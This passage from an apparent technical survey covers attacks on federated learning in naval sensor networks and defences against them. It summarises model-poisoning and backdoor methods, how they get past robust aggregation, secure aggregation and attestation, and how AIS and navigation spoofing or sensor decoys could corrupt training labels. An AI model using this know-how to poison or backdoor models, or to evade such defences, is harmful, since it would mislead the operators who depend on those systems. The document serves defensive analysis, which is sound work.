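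FLShield, a defence from 2024, also uses validation by other nodes. According to Zhang and colleagues, it combines accuracy on validation data with a comparison of directions like the one in FLTrust.

### Penalising likeness and removing outliers

FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, needs no trusted data. The server records each node's past updates and reduces the weight of nodes whose updates are too similar, on the assumption that colluding attackers share a goal while honest nodes differ. Krum relies on the opposite assumption and favours updates that are close to others. Fang and colleagues object that FoolsGold can stop only attacks with reversed labels, which the older rules already handle. Similarity is also an unreliable sign of an attack in a sensor network. Two honest cameras above the same harbour would lose weight because their updates are similar, while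 a single captured ship would keep its weight because no other node sends updates like its own.

In FLAME, the server groups the updates by similarity and drops those outside the main group. It clips the rest to a limit it adjusts each round, then adds noise. An update that gets through the grouping step therefore still has limited influence. *DOPA* (2025), a study of backdoors planted by a single node, sets the main group's minimum size at the total number of nodes minus the number of attackers the server expects. With ten ships and two expected attackers, the group needs eight members. If the enemy has captured three ships, the other seven are too few to form the group.

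FLAME largely withstood the attacks by Zhao and colleagues, but not XFED. *FTA* reports that its adaptive triggers got through FLAME too.

Yue and colleagues conclude that none of the leading defences is reliable when the server doesn't know how many attackers there are or what methods they use. They propose switching between several defences, so that one can make up for another's weakness. They then built an attack, Trapsetter, that still did 5% to 15% more damage than earlier attacks.

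### Surviving a malicious majority

Two recent defences are meant to work even when most nodes are malicious. *FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats each node's model as a list of numbers and drops any model that the server can calculate by adding up multiples of the ones it keeps. If three nodes send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the server can drop the third because it is the sum of the first two. The server then averages the remaining models.

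Xiong and colleagues tested ten nodes, two to eight of which swapped two labels in their training data. The attack success rate stayed low until more than half the nodes were malicious on CIFAR-10 and more than 70% on CIFAR-100. Training on CIFAR-10 took 63 minutes, compared with 44 for median aggregation.

The explanation is less convincing than the results. Ten lists of millions of numbers are almost never exact combinations of each other, even when some come from poisoned nodes, so the method should normally keep them all. In the small example, the algebra doesn't show which of the three models is false. An attacker who knew the rule could make a copied model count as independent by changing one number slightly. Xiong and colleagues did not test such an attacker or any form of model poisoning.

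EnCAgg does have such a test. Zhang and colleagues replace trusted data with at least two nodes the server knows to be honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates differ most. It uses the distances between the known honest nodes' updates to decide how close updates must be to belong together, and keeps the group around those nodes' updates. A small neural network adds artificial points at the group's edge so honest updates just outside can join it.

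On CIFAR-10 with 20 nodes, accuracy was 82% without an attack. It stayed above 80% when 12 of the nodes were malicious and used Min-Max or the shifts from *A Little Is Enough*. With every other defence tested, accuracy fell to about 20% or less. The malicious nodes decided in each round whether to attack, so false updates were not always in the majority.

An attacker who knows EnCAgg can keep an update normal in the two directions that the server examines and alter it in the others. Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg against such an attacker, who knew its rule and the honest updates. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious nodes and 94.7% with 60%, where FLTrust's was 76%. Even plain averaging reached 95.5% with 10% malicious nodes, so the attack was evidently too mild at that level to show much about any defence.

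The assumption that certain nodes are known to be honest is harder to meet at sea than in a simulation. A navy might choose ships under its own command and use remote attestation, a cryptographic proof that a device runs unmodified software. But if a decoy deceives the radar on one of those ships, the server will judge the other updates against that ship's harmful one.

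## From 2021: Checking hidden updates and proving that a node is unmodified

Most of the defences so far need a server that can inspect each node's update, which allies may not want to allow. An update contains less information than the recordings behind it, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstructed private training data from individual updates. A reconstructed ship image could reveal the details that allies keep their recordings at home to protect. Encryption can hide the individual updates and show the server only their sum, but then the server can't check for false ones.

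### Masks that cancel out

This kind of cryptography is called secure aggregation. In the protocol Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, every pair of nodes agrees on a secret random number for each parameter. One node adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server sums the updates.

In the example below, a camera tower, a ship's radar and a drone each report a change to one parameter. The tower and the radar share the secret number 317, the tower and the drone share 542, and the radar and the drone share 128. All sums wrap around at 1,000, like a clock, and results above 500 stand for negative numbers.

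| Node | Real change | Masks | Number the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera tower | 20 | +317, +542 | 879 |
| Ship's radar | 40 | −317, +128 | 851 |
| Drone | −10 | −542, −128 | 320 |

The three numbers add up to 2,050, which wraps around to 50, the correct total. Each number by itself looks random. If an adversary captures the drone and reports −400 instead of −10, the server receives 930 instead of 320, which looks no more suspicious. The total becomes 660, which represents −340.

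A lost connection also corrupts the total. Without the drone's message, the server gets 730, which is the sum of the other two changes plus 670 in masks that nothing cancels. The nodes therefore share in advance the information needed to rebuild each other's masks. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2022) notes that handling such dropouts makes these protocols substantially more complex.

The total can also reveal information. If whoever runs the server also controls the radar and the drone, they can subtract those two nodes' changes from the total and read the tower's. *SRATTA* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the combined models to recover training examples and identify which ones came from the same node. The attack requires a particular kind of first layer in the network. Researchers in the Virginia Tech project on military federated learning presented another attack on secure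 aggregation, Scale-MIA, in 2025.

Krum and similar rules need the distances between updates, and Lycklama and colleagues consider such rules too computationally demanding to run on encrypted updates. The BREA system runs Multi-Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals all the distances between them.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

Clipping is easier to adapt, because the server can judge the size of each update without looking at the others. The server can't clip hidden updates itself, so each node has to prove that its update is within the limit.

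In RoFL, a node with a value $w$ and a mask $r$ for some parameter sends

$$\left(g^{w}h^{r},\; g^{r}\right),$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. This is a commitment, which hides $w$ but prevents the node from changing it later. Multiplying the commitments of all the nodes gives a commitment to the sum of their values, so the server can still aggregate. The second part lets it check that the masks really add up to the total it needs to remove. The original protocol had no such check, and a captured node could make the result arbitrary by using inconsistent masks.

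The node also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify a statement about the update without learning anything else. The proof can show that every parameter is within a limit, or that the length of the whole update is below a limit. A proof about length must also show that each parameter is within a limit, because the arithmetic wraps around. On the clock of 1,000, a change of 100 has a square of 10,000, which wraps around to zero, so a large change would appear to add nothing to the length.

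For a model with 262,000 parameters, proving the length took 157 seconds on a powerful machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one. The server needed about 20 seconds per node to check the proofs. Each node sent 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without encryption. At that ratio, the 7-megabyte update of the image classifier that McMahan and colleagues tested would grow to nearly 480 megabytes per round, which is too much for a slow satellite link.

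RoFL can save computing time by checking only a random sample of parameters. The server chooses which ones to check after the nodes have committed to their values. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, about 3,700 random checks will miss this less than once in 100 million times. For the same model, random checking cut a powerful node's computing time from 154 seconds to 9, but hardly changed the traffic. An attacker who enlarged only a handful of parameters would usually escape detection. Lycklama and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such an attack, but expect it to be very hard to build.

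*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the nodes check each other. Each node splits its update into shares, so that a large enough group of nodes can combine their shares to rebuild the update, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. For example, the tower hides its change of 20 in the line $20 + 7x$ and gives three other nodes the values at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 27, 34 and 41. Any two of these values determine the line and therefore the 20. (The real protocol again uses numbers that wrap around, so that one share reveals nothing.) If the radar hides its 40 in $40 + 3x$ in the same way, each of the three nodes can add its two shares, giving 70, 80 and 90. These sums lie on the line $60 + 10x$, from which the server learns only the total of 60.

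A node splits the proof that its update obeys the rule into shares, just as it splits the update itself. Each of the other nodes checks its share and reports to the server, which uses the surplus shares to correct false reports. With ten ships, nine others hold shares of each update, and the method can correct false reports from at most two of them. It also removes bad updates instead of only detecting them, so a single captured node cannot stop training by sending one in every round.

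EIFFeL supports any rule that judges one update at a time using public information. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four of them:

- a limit on the update's length;
- a limit on its distance from an update computed on clean public data;
- a comparison with the direction of an update computed on such data, somewhat like FLTrust;
- a comparison with the direction of the last shared update.

Every node, including a captured one, needs a copy of the rule, so a navy couldn't keep its reference update secret. Rules that compare the nodes' updates with each other, such as the median, don't work with this scheme.

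With 100 nodes, 10% of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for a model with only 1,000 parameters. At 10,000 parameters, each node handled 132 megabytes of data. The traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters but with the square of the number of nodes, so a small federation has much less of it. For ten ships, one of them malicious, this scaling suggests about 220 megabytes per ship per round for the classifier of McMahan and colleagues.

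### Two servers instead of one

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) avoids the most demanding proofs by using two servers with different owners. A node splits each value into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. For example, it might split 20 into 613 and 407, which add up to 20 if only the last three digits are kept. The servers jointly compute the length of the update without putting the parts together, and reject the update if it is too long. This computation uses up random numbers that would take the servers a lot of work to generate, so the nodes supply most of them and the servers check that they are valid.

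A dishonest server could try to learn an update by sending false messages to the other server. Each node can work out in advance the messages the two servers should exchange, and it sends both servers a short digest of them. If the real messages don't match the digest, the honest server stops processing the node's update. The updates stay private as long as one server is honest, but a dishonest server can still falsify the combined model.

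Rathee and colleagues compared their system with the published results for RoFL, using 48 nodes and a limit on length. The per-node data below are the total divided by 48.

| Parameters | RoFL: time | ELSA: time | RoFL: data per node | ELSA: data per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 278 s | 1.9 s | 17 MB | 10 MB |
| 273,000 | 2,229 s | 7.3 s | 79 MB | 44 MB |
| 818,000 | 4,742 s | 18.1 s | 238 MB | 131 MB |

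ELSA largely solves the problem of computing time, but a node still sends about 40 times as much data as it would without encryption. A node with a poor link can send less by leaving the servers to generate the random numbers. Each node also sends just one message per round and can then go offline, which would suit a ship better than several exchanges with nine others.

Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up two servers that would not collude. Allied navies might find this easier, since each already has its own computers and reasons not to hand over its partners' secrets.

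Allies that share a single server may also worry that whoever runs it will send back a false model. *EIFL* (2026) lets nodes detect a forged result. In a test with 20 nodes and 60,000 values, each node needed about 1.4 seconds of computing and sent about 370 kilobytes, roughly one and a half times the size of the plain values. Checking the server's arithmetic evidently takes far fewer resources than checking the nodes' updates.

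### Attacks that pass the size check

Lycklama and colleagues also tested a size limit that the server can enforce, set at 1.5 times the median length of the updates. Model replacement by one node in a single round failed. An attacker who used one node in every round also failed to plant a backdoor for common inputs, such as one that makes the model read ordinary 7s as 1s. The attack success rate stayed below 10%.

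With rare inputs, however, the attack success rate reached 50% even though every update was within the limit. This took 75 rounds for 7s written in the European style and 500 rounds for the Southwest Airlines planes that Wang and colleagues had also used. Attackers who only poisoned their data could plant such backdoors too. Adding an artificial trigger to common images made them behave much like rare ones.

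Lycklama and colleagues regard this as a minor concern in practice, because a server that picks phones at random from a huge pool will rarely pick the same attacker again. But in a navy with ten ships, a captured ship would probably take part in almost every round, and the inputs that matter most, missile boats, are rare.

The success of the backdoor for ordinary 7s also depended on what share of the nodes the attacker controlled in each round. It almost never worked at 6.6% or less, but worked more than half the time at 26.7%. In a group of ten ships, one captured ship (10%) falls between these figures, and three (30%) are above both.

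### A private scheme that leaked

Ma and colleagues designed ShieldFL to keep updates private while comparing their directions to find poisoned ones. Nodes encrypt their updates, and two servers compare each with a reference update. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* that this comparison reveals the updates.

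The servers hide the updates during the comparison by adding the same random noise to all of them and to the reference. Suppose the noise is 600 and the three nodes' changes are again 20, 40 and −10. The hidden values are then 620, 640 and 590. An attacker who controls the drone and sees these values knows that −10 became 590, so they can work out that the noise is 600 and subtract it to recover the other two changes. Even without a captured node, anyone who sees the hidden values can calculate exactly how far apart the updates are.

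Using the same noise for every update keeps the differences between them intact, so the comparison still gives the right answer once the servers remove the noise. Separate noise for each update would hide more, but the servers would need a more complicated way of comparing the updates. Wu and colleagues propose such a method, though it can't guarantee a correct result if one of the servers is malicious. They also cite leaks that other researchers found in two similar schemes, PEFL and LSFL.

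The flaw affects privacy and doesn't by itself help anyone poison the model. It would still be serious for a coalition, because one captured drone could expose every update that a partner had agreed to share only in encrypted form.

### Proving which program ran

A size proof doesn't show how a node produced its update, but remote attestation can show that the node's software was unmodified. It relies on an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a protected part of the processor that the ordinary software can't read or change. The enclave holds a signing key, so an attacker who takes over the ordinary software can't forge the enclave's signature.

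Attestation is the first part of the Virginia Tech project, which the US Navy funds. Virginia Tech wants nodes to prove the integrity of their data and their training program, and plans to use the results when combining updates. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, the main published result. The Office of Naval Research supported the work, which was presented at a military communications conference.

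At the start of a round, the server sends each node the shared model and a fresh random number, called a challenge. While the node trains, a recorder in the enclave logs the order in which the program's parts run. It also watches the important variables. The loaded images, the learning rate and the batch size must not change during training. The model's parameters may change, but only through the proper training steps. At the end the enclave signs

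$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(H(CF,\, CV,\, \delta,\, ch)\big),$$

where $CF$ is the log of the program's path, $CV$ the record of the variables, $\delta$ the update and $ch$ the challenge. $H$ condenses them into a short code. The server checks the signature, compares the log with the path that the genuine program should take, and looks for forbidden changes to the variables. It discards the update if anything is wrong. An attacker can't replace the update afterwards, because the signature covers it, or send an old one again, because the challenge would be out of date.

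The experiments simulated 100 nodes. One attack overwrote honest updates with backdoored ones. On CIFAR-10 photographs with uneven data, its success rate was 99.9% against Krum, 67.8% against plain averaging and 26.5% against FLTrust. Sentinel reduced the rate to zero, as in all eight tests of targeted attacks. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because all the attacks tampered with the running training program, which is what Sentinel is designed to detect. The results show that Sentinel can catch such tampering without mistaking unusual honest data for an attack, which Krum can't do.

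On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, attestation made training 9% to 20% slower and used less than 1% more memory. The server checked a report in 2 to 6 milliseconds. The reports grow with the amount of training, reaching 119 kilobytes for one pass through 256 images. At that rate, a camera tower that trains on 6,000 images five times would produce a report of about 14 megabytes, twice the size of the 7-megabyte update.

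### From the sensor reading to the update

Sentinel protects the images only after the program has loaded them, so an attacker could alter them in storage before then. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy via Stateful Proofs* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) extends the proof back to the sensor with a system called SLAPP.

The node first proves that its dataset is empty. For each new reading, it proves that the genuine sensor program took the reading and added it to the dataset. The protected part of the chip then stores a fingerprint of the updated dataset. Before training, the chip checks that the dataset still matches the fingerprint. It then signs the trained parameters together with the program and the server's instructions. Each request carries a higher number than the last, so an attacker can't reuse an old one. The server receives proof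 of all these steps without seeing the data.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built this on a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of memory and trained it to forecast electricity use from 120 readings. A proven reading took 0.68 seconds and training took 3.8 seconds. Fingerprinting the program took most of the time for a reading, so a faster chip would help. In the standard version, the chip also runs no other tasks until it has finished, which would be awkward for a radar that has to keep tracking ships, but they describe a way to relax this restriction.

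*ExclaveFL* (Guo and Paverd, 2024) likewise links proofs for each step of training into one record. Its protected environments guarantee only that the computation is correct. They contain no secrets for the software to manage, so an attacker has nothing to steal from them. The system lengthened training by less than 12%.

An enclave can also ease the conflict between privacy and inspection if it runs on the server. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, SEAR, in which nodes check the server's enclave by attestation and then send it their encrypted updates. The enclave can apply a robust rule to the individual updates without showing them to the server's owner. Allies would then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the navy that runs the server.

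### Ships out of contact and ships in enemy hands

Sentinel needs a new challenge in every round. A ship that receives one and then loses contact can keep training and deliver its signed report later, but the server may have moved on to another round by then. A ship that was already out of contact has no challenge to sign. SLAPP depends on the link even more, because the server has to authorise every reading. A camera that loses its connection for a week would have no provable images from that week.

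One aim of Virginia Tech's project is asynchronous attestation for small devices with sporadic links, meaning proofs that don't require both sides to be connected at the same time. The project's publications up to October 2025 include a paper on federated learning over constrained connections, but none with asynchronous attestation in its title. The Sentinel experiments didn't test lost links. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding timestamps from a protected clock, which could show when an offline node did its work.

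Physical capture is a harder problem. Sentinel and SLAPP are designed for attackers who break in through software. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude physical manipulation of the hardware, and Zhang and colleagues say that a full defence against it needs further research. An enemy who seizes a patrol boat has physical access to its processor and can sign anything if they manage to extract the signing key.

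### Genuine software, false recording

Even perfect attestation can't show that the recorded data is accurate, only that the right program ran on it. For example, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Self-supervised federated GNSS spoofing detection with opportunistic data*, point out that authenticating satellite navigation signals would not fully prevent spoofing, because an attacker can record genuine signals and retransmit them. SLAPP would correctly certify that the resulting false position came from the receiver, and Sentinel would correctly certify the training that followed.

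The same is true of a radar that records a decoy, or of software that copies a ship's class from a false AIS message. The resulting update has a normal length and a valid signature. If the server also uses secure aggregation, operators can't inspect the individual updates to identify which radar recorded the decoy.

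## From 2021: False signals that become training data

There is no publicly documented case of an adversary using false signals to poison a military federated learning system. But deception of ship-tracking systems is well documented, and software can use data from those systems to label training images.

### Ships that were somewhere else

In June 2021, AIS logs showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing within a few kilometres of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. But according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory (2021), a live webcam showed the ship docked at Odessa. The BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* reports that the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch found nearly 100 naval ships whose AIS positions may have been falsified, including 11 from the Royal Navy.

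False positions can have several causes. Bjorn Bergman of Global Fishing Watch told Euronews (2021) that some AIS units always transmit flipped coordinates, which are easy to spot because they put ships in the Himalayas. More rarely, a ship receives manipulated satellite navigation signals and unintentionally broadcasts the wrong position. Someone can also simulate an entire track and insert it into the data. Al Jazeera (2026) reports that the tracking company MarineTraffic distinguishes navigation spoofing, which comes from outside the ship and affects several ships at once, from AIS spoofing, in which a ship deliberately broadcasts false information about itself.

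Both occurred near the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. In March, interference off the United Arab Emirates made ships appear to sail in straight lines towards the strait when they were stationary or moving elsewhere. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) cites more than 600 disruptions of satellite navigation in the area within 24 hours. In November, an Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", seemed to pass a US naval blockade. The ship had no recorded earlier voyages and no International Maritime Organization number, a identifier that a vessel keeps for its whole working life. Analysts quoted in gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) thought it might not exist.

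A real ship can also sail under a false identity. USM's *Russian warship ‘disguised’ while escorting shadow fleet tankers* summarises a BBC investigation of the Russian corvette Boykiy, which crossed the English Channel in June 2025 while broadcasting a fake identification code. Tracking services listed it as another vessel that had used the code before. The BBC identified the corvette from satellite images, tracking data and a video of it passing under a Danish bridge.

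None of these was an attack on federated learning, and the people responsible probably wanted to mislead human observers. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) expect that to change. They argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as armed forces rely more on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting those data becomes a military strategy in itself.

### From a false report to a false label

A ship in a satellite radar image may be little more than a bright shape on dark water. Software can label it by looking up which vessel reported being there at that moment and copying the vessel's type from AIS. OpenSARShip, a public dataset from 2017, pairs 11,346 radar images of ships with AIS messages. The images come from 41 scenes recorded by the European Sentinel-1 satellites.

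A false report can mislabel an image only if there is an image to match it with. HMS Defender was not at the positions in its false track, so the track could have mislabelled only another vessel that happened to be there. A fishing boat might then have entered the training set as a warship. The Boykiy case is more dangerous for a classifier. The ship was at its reported position, so the software would have found a good match and attached the wrong identity to a clear image of a corvette.

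Navigation spoofing can mislabel several ships at once. Suppose five ships of different types sail in a line, 1 kilometre apart, and spoofing shifts every reported position 1 kilometre forward. Each ship's report now coincides with the image of the ship ahead, so the first four images receive the wrong labels and the last receives none. A stricter limit on the distance between image and report wouldn't remove the four false matches, because their positions coincide.

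An operator who labels images by hand can avoid this only by judging each image independently. Bresnick and Probasco describe how US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Their account doesn't attribute the error to spoofing, but it shows that people can adopt a machine's mistake. A label they enter afterwards would look like an independent human judgement.

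Labels can also pass from one sensor to another. If a camera model recognises a ferry, software can give that label to the radar image from the same moment. This reduces the manual labelling needed to train a radar classifier, but it transfers the camera's errors. A disguise that works only on the camera could therefore corrupt the radar classifier even though the radar measured the ship correctly.

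### Models that label their own recordings

A navy has far more recordings than people to label them. Semi-supervised learning makes use of the rest by letting the model provide the missing labels. The model first learns from a small labelled set and then classifies each unlabelled image $u$. In a common version, it trains on its own answer only if

$$\max_c\, p(c \mid u) \ge \tau,$$

where $p(c \mid u)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.95. The software then alters the image, for example by changing its colours or covering part of it, and trains the model to give the same answer for the altered version.

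Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, showed that an attacker who controls a few unlabelled images can plant a backdoor this way. The attacker adds a faint pattern to images that belong to the target class. The model labels them correctly, with high confidence, and gradually learns to associate the pattern with the class. Poisoning 0.2% of the unlabelled data was enough to make the model misclassify more than 80% of test images that contained the pattern. The attacker needed no control over labels and no knowledge of the training method, and the attack got past the leading backdoor defences of the time.

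The confidence threshold gives no protection here, because the poisoned images are easy to classify and their labels are right. In a set of 100,000 recordings, 0.2% is 200, which a busy harbour camera could collect in a few days. But Shejwalkar and colleagues edited image files from standard datasets and trained a single central model. A pattern on a real hull would have to work despite changes in distance, light and weather, and in a federation its effect would also have to persist after averaging with updates from nodes that never saw it.

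Federated learning adds its own risk if every node uses the shared model to label its recordings. Once the model has learned a false rule, all the nodes may produce labels that follow it, including nodes that the attacker's signal never reached. Their updates would then agree with each other and reinforce the error in the next round. The nodes could at least check against a small set of images that people have labelled and the model never relabels.

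### Federated models of ship movements

Some models learn directly from AIS reports instead of images. In *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Movement Data*, Graser, Weissenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained one to recognise unusual behaviour by cargo ships, tankers and passenger ships near Gothenburg. The model divides the sea into grid cells and stores prototypes for each cell, which are typical combinations of position, speed and course. During training, a report close to an existing prototype adjusts it, and one that differs too much creates a new prototype. After training, the model flags a report as a position anomaly if no prototype is nearby.

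A false track could therefore teach the model that a route is normal. If a simulated tanker crosses an empty part of the sea during training, its reports create prototypes there, and the model may no longer flag a real ship on the same route as a position anomaly. The straight lines near Hormuz in March 2026 could have had this effect on any model trained on that day's reports without filtering.

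One false message can also reach several nodes. Graser and colleagues simulated three AIS antennas with overlapping ranges of about 13 kilometres. Together they held 66 million training records from about 45 million messages, so each message appeared in about 1.5 training sets on average. A server that treated agreement between antennas as confirmation would count the same transmission more than once.

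Federated training reduced the data sent to the server from 23.4 to 0.44 gigabytes over a year. The federated model flagged 60% of the reports that a centrally trained model flagged, along with some that the central model didn't. The data contain no verified anomalies, so nobody knows which model was right more often or how many false tracks were in the training data. Graser and colleagues did not test poisoning.

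The model is also part of VesselEdge, a system that turns ships into mobile AIS receivers. *Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage* (Gräupl, Reisenbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was designed for rescue ships with links of tens of kilobits per second. Each ship keeps training its model on the reports it receives, and control rooms in different organisations can exchange trained models. When the link can't carry every report, the software gives four times the usual priority to vessels that have recently behaved unusually. In a test that kept only 10% of the reports, this raised the number of anomalies that reached the shore from 721 to 1,486 out of 5,920.

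An attacker could exploit this priority rule with false signals in two ways. Invented tracks that look unusual could fill the link's limited capacity, and a model that had learned a false route as normal would give ships on that route lower priority. Gräupl and colleagues used historical data and tested neither possibility. An operator could limit the damage by reserving part of the link for a random sample of reports, regardless of the priority the model assigns them.

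### One decoy and twenty radars

A spoofer has much less control than someone who has captured a node, because a spoofer can only influence what the sensor records. Genuine software does the rest, and the spoofer usually can't see the result. In the test by Bhagoji and colleagues, even an attack that put 1,000 mislabelled copies of an image on one node failed.

However, those copies were all on one node, whereas a decoy in a strait is visible to every radar that covers it. Suppose a federation has 20 radars with equal weight, 12 of which watch the same strait. For one parameter, training on genuine echoes produces a change of −0.2, and training on data that include the decoy produces a change of 0.6. The table shows what the server computes if 9 or 12 radars record the decoy. The trimmed mean removes four values at each end, and Krum is configured for at most eight false updates.

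| Rule | 9 radars record the decoy | 12 radars record the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Median | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Krum | −0.2 | 0.6 |

When the decoy deceives nine of the 20 radars, the median and Krum remove its influence completely. When it deceives 12, they instead remove the influence of the eight radars that recorded only genuine echoes, and the result is worse than a plain average. The enemy has captured no nodes, every update has a normal size, and every node would pass attestation.

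The example assumes that the decoy dominates what each radar learns about this parameter. Ten decoy images among 3,000 would hardly affect most of the model. But if the radar has only five genuine images of missile boats and an operator labels the ten decoys as missile boats, two-thirds of the images in that class are false. Spoofing is therefore most effective against rare classes, which stealthy backdoors also exploit.

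A server could treat the 12 radars as one source, because their errors are likely to have the same cause. It would then have nine values, eight of them −0.2, and the median would be correct. To do this, the server has to know which areas the radars cover, and an ally may not want to disclose that. The method would also suppress accurate data if the 12 radars had recorded a new type of vessel that really was in the strait, since the numbers could be the same. The server can tell the two cases apart only with evidence about the signal itself.

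### Testing the signal

A sensor can obtain such evidence by changing its own signal unpredictably and checking that the response changes too. Shoukry and colleagues developed this idea in *PyCRA* (2015), a method for sensors that transmit a signal and listen for its echo. The sensor goes silent at random moments. A genuine echo then disappears, but a transmitter producing false echoes can be detected if it keeps sending. To escape detection, the attacker has to notice the silence and stop transmitting before the sensor can detect the false signal.

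The method can't expose a decoy that only reflects the radar's own pulse, such as the aluminium strips of 1944, because the echo stops when the pulse does. It also doesn't work for cameras and AIS receivers, which don't transmit. Checking these sensors requires a comparison with another source, as when the webcam at Odessa contradicted the AIS track of HMS Defender.

### Agreement between sensors

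Walter and colleagues built such comparisons into a system for uncrewed ships. Separate models detect vessels on AIS, radar and camera displays, and each gives a contact a confidence $C_0$ between 0 and 1. Three checks follow. The software looks for the contact on the other sensors, compares its positions, and compares the length and width reported on AIS with the size of the radar echo. Each check raises or lowers the confidence by a fixed amount:

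$$C = \min\Big(1,\ \max\big(0,\ C_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \delta_k s_k\big)\Big),$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the contact passes check $k$ and −1 if it fails, and $\delta_k$ is the size of the adjustment. With adjustments of 0.3, a false tanker detected with a confidence of 0.74 drops to zero if it fails all three checks. If an attacker places a buoy under the false AIS position, the contact may pass the first two, but a buoy's echo is too small for a tanker.

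Walter and colleagues recorded their data with an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024 and also demonstrated attacks and defences at sea. For the measured spoofing tests, they inserted false AIS messages into the system and added false contacts to the radar images. The results therefore show how the system handles false contacts, but not how hard it is to create them at sea. Confidence scores should be near 1 for real vessels and near 0 for false ones, and the table gives their mean squared error.

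| Test | Detection models alone | With the three checks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Small changes to the displayed image | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Misleading patch in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| One spoofed contact | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The 100% reduction in loss applies only to a single spoofed contact. With three, the reduction was 20%, and the protected system was as wrong as the unprotected models had been with one. Walter and colleagues write that additional false contacts give the checks more information. This fits the improvement from three contacts to five, but not the much larger deterioration from one to three. False AIS and radar contacts may have confirmed each other by chance when several were on the display.

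The checks increased processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, and Walter and colleagues note that the load could be a problem on small devices. A real vessel can also fail the checks. A stealth ship that appears on camera but not on radar looks like a false contact, so a node that trained only on confirmed contacts might discard the images its navy most needs.

All these results concern trained models in use. Walter and colleagues did not test the checks against poisoning. They only inferred that the checks would help, for example by exposing a model that has learned to mistake a marked buoy for a tanker. The same checks could also be used to screen recordings before they enter a training set, but that would need its own test.

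### When one object deceives every sensor

Combining sensors forces a choice between two kinds of error. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of deceiving each of three sensors, independently of the others.

| A vessel counts as present if | Chance of inventing a vessel | Chance of hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors detect it | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| At least two detect it | 10.4% | 10.4% |
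| At least one detects it | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Requiring strict agreement between sensors keeps out false vessels but makes real ones easier to hide. An image of a hidden vessel can then enter the training set labelled "empty sea". The low figures also depend on the sensors failing independently, and research on self-driving cars has shown that this assumption can be wrong.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, hid a parked car from a test vehicle with lidar (which measures distance with laser light), a camera and radar. They used two small objects of a single type that affected all three sensors by reflection alone. The test vehicle approached from 30 metres to 5. Without the objects, lidar detected the car in 97% of recordings, the camera in 99% and radar in all of them. With the objects, lidar detected it in 4%, the camera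 in 7% and radar in none. Even when a detection by any one sensor was enough, the system found the car in only 10% of recordings. If the sensors had failed independently, the chance of hiding the car from all three would have been about 89%, so the attack succeeded mainly because it was highly effective against each sensor.

Zhu and colleagues also tested six other systems on 100 scenes from a public dataset, using simulated radar signals. Detection fell from 100% to 10% or less in every case. Some of these systems depended almost entirely on one sensor. By their measure, lidar accounted for 90% of the response in one lidar-radar system, and radar accounted for 99% in one camera-radar system. A naval system with three sensors may therefore also depend almost entirely on one.

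These experiments show that deceiving several sensors doesn't always require several coordinated attacks. However, the attacker knew the complete detection system and could choose the location, and the distances were very short by naval standards, so the results don't show that anyone could hide a ship this way.

Disagreement between sensors remains a useful warning when only one of them is producing false data. In *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues studied malicious hardware hidden inside a car's camera or lidar. Attacks on the camera alone had little effect because the system relied on lidar for distances, but attacks on lidar could cause emergency braking or collisions. A monitor that compared the two sensors reduced the success rate of attacks that added fake objects to below 20%. A new way of combining the sensors' detections kept safety-critical incidents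 below 5% for all the attacks tested. Like the experiments by Walter and Zhu and their colleagues, these tests targeted models in use and didn't examine what the models would learn from the false recordings.

### Learning to recognise navigation spoofing

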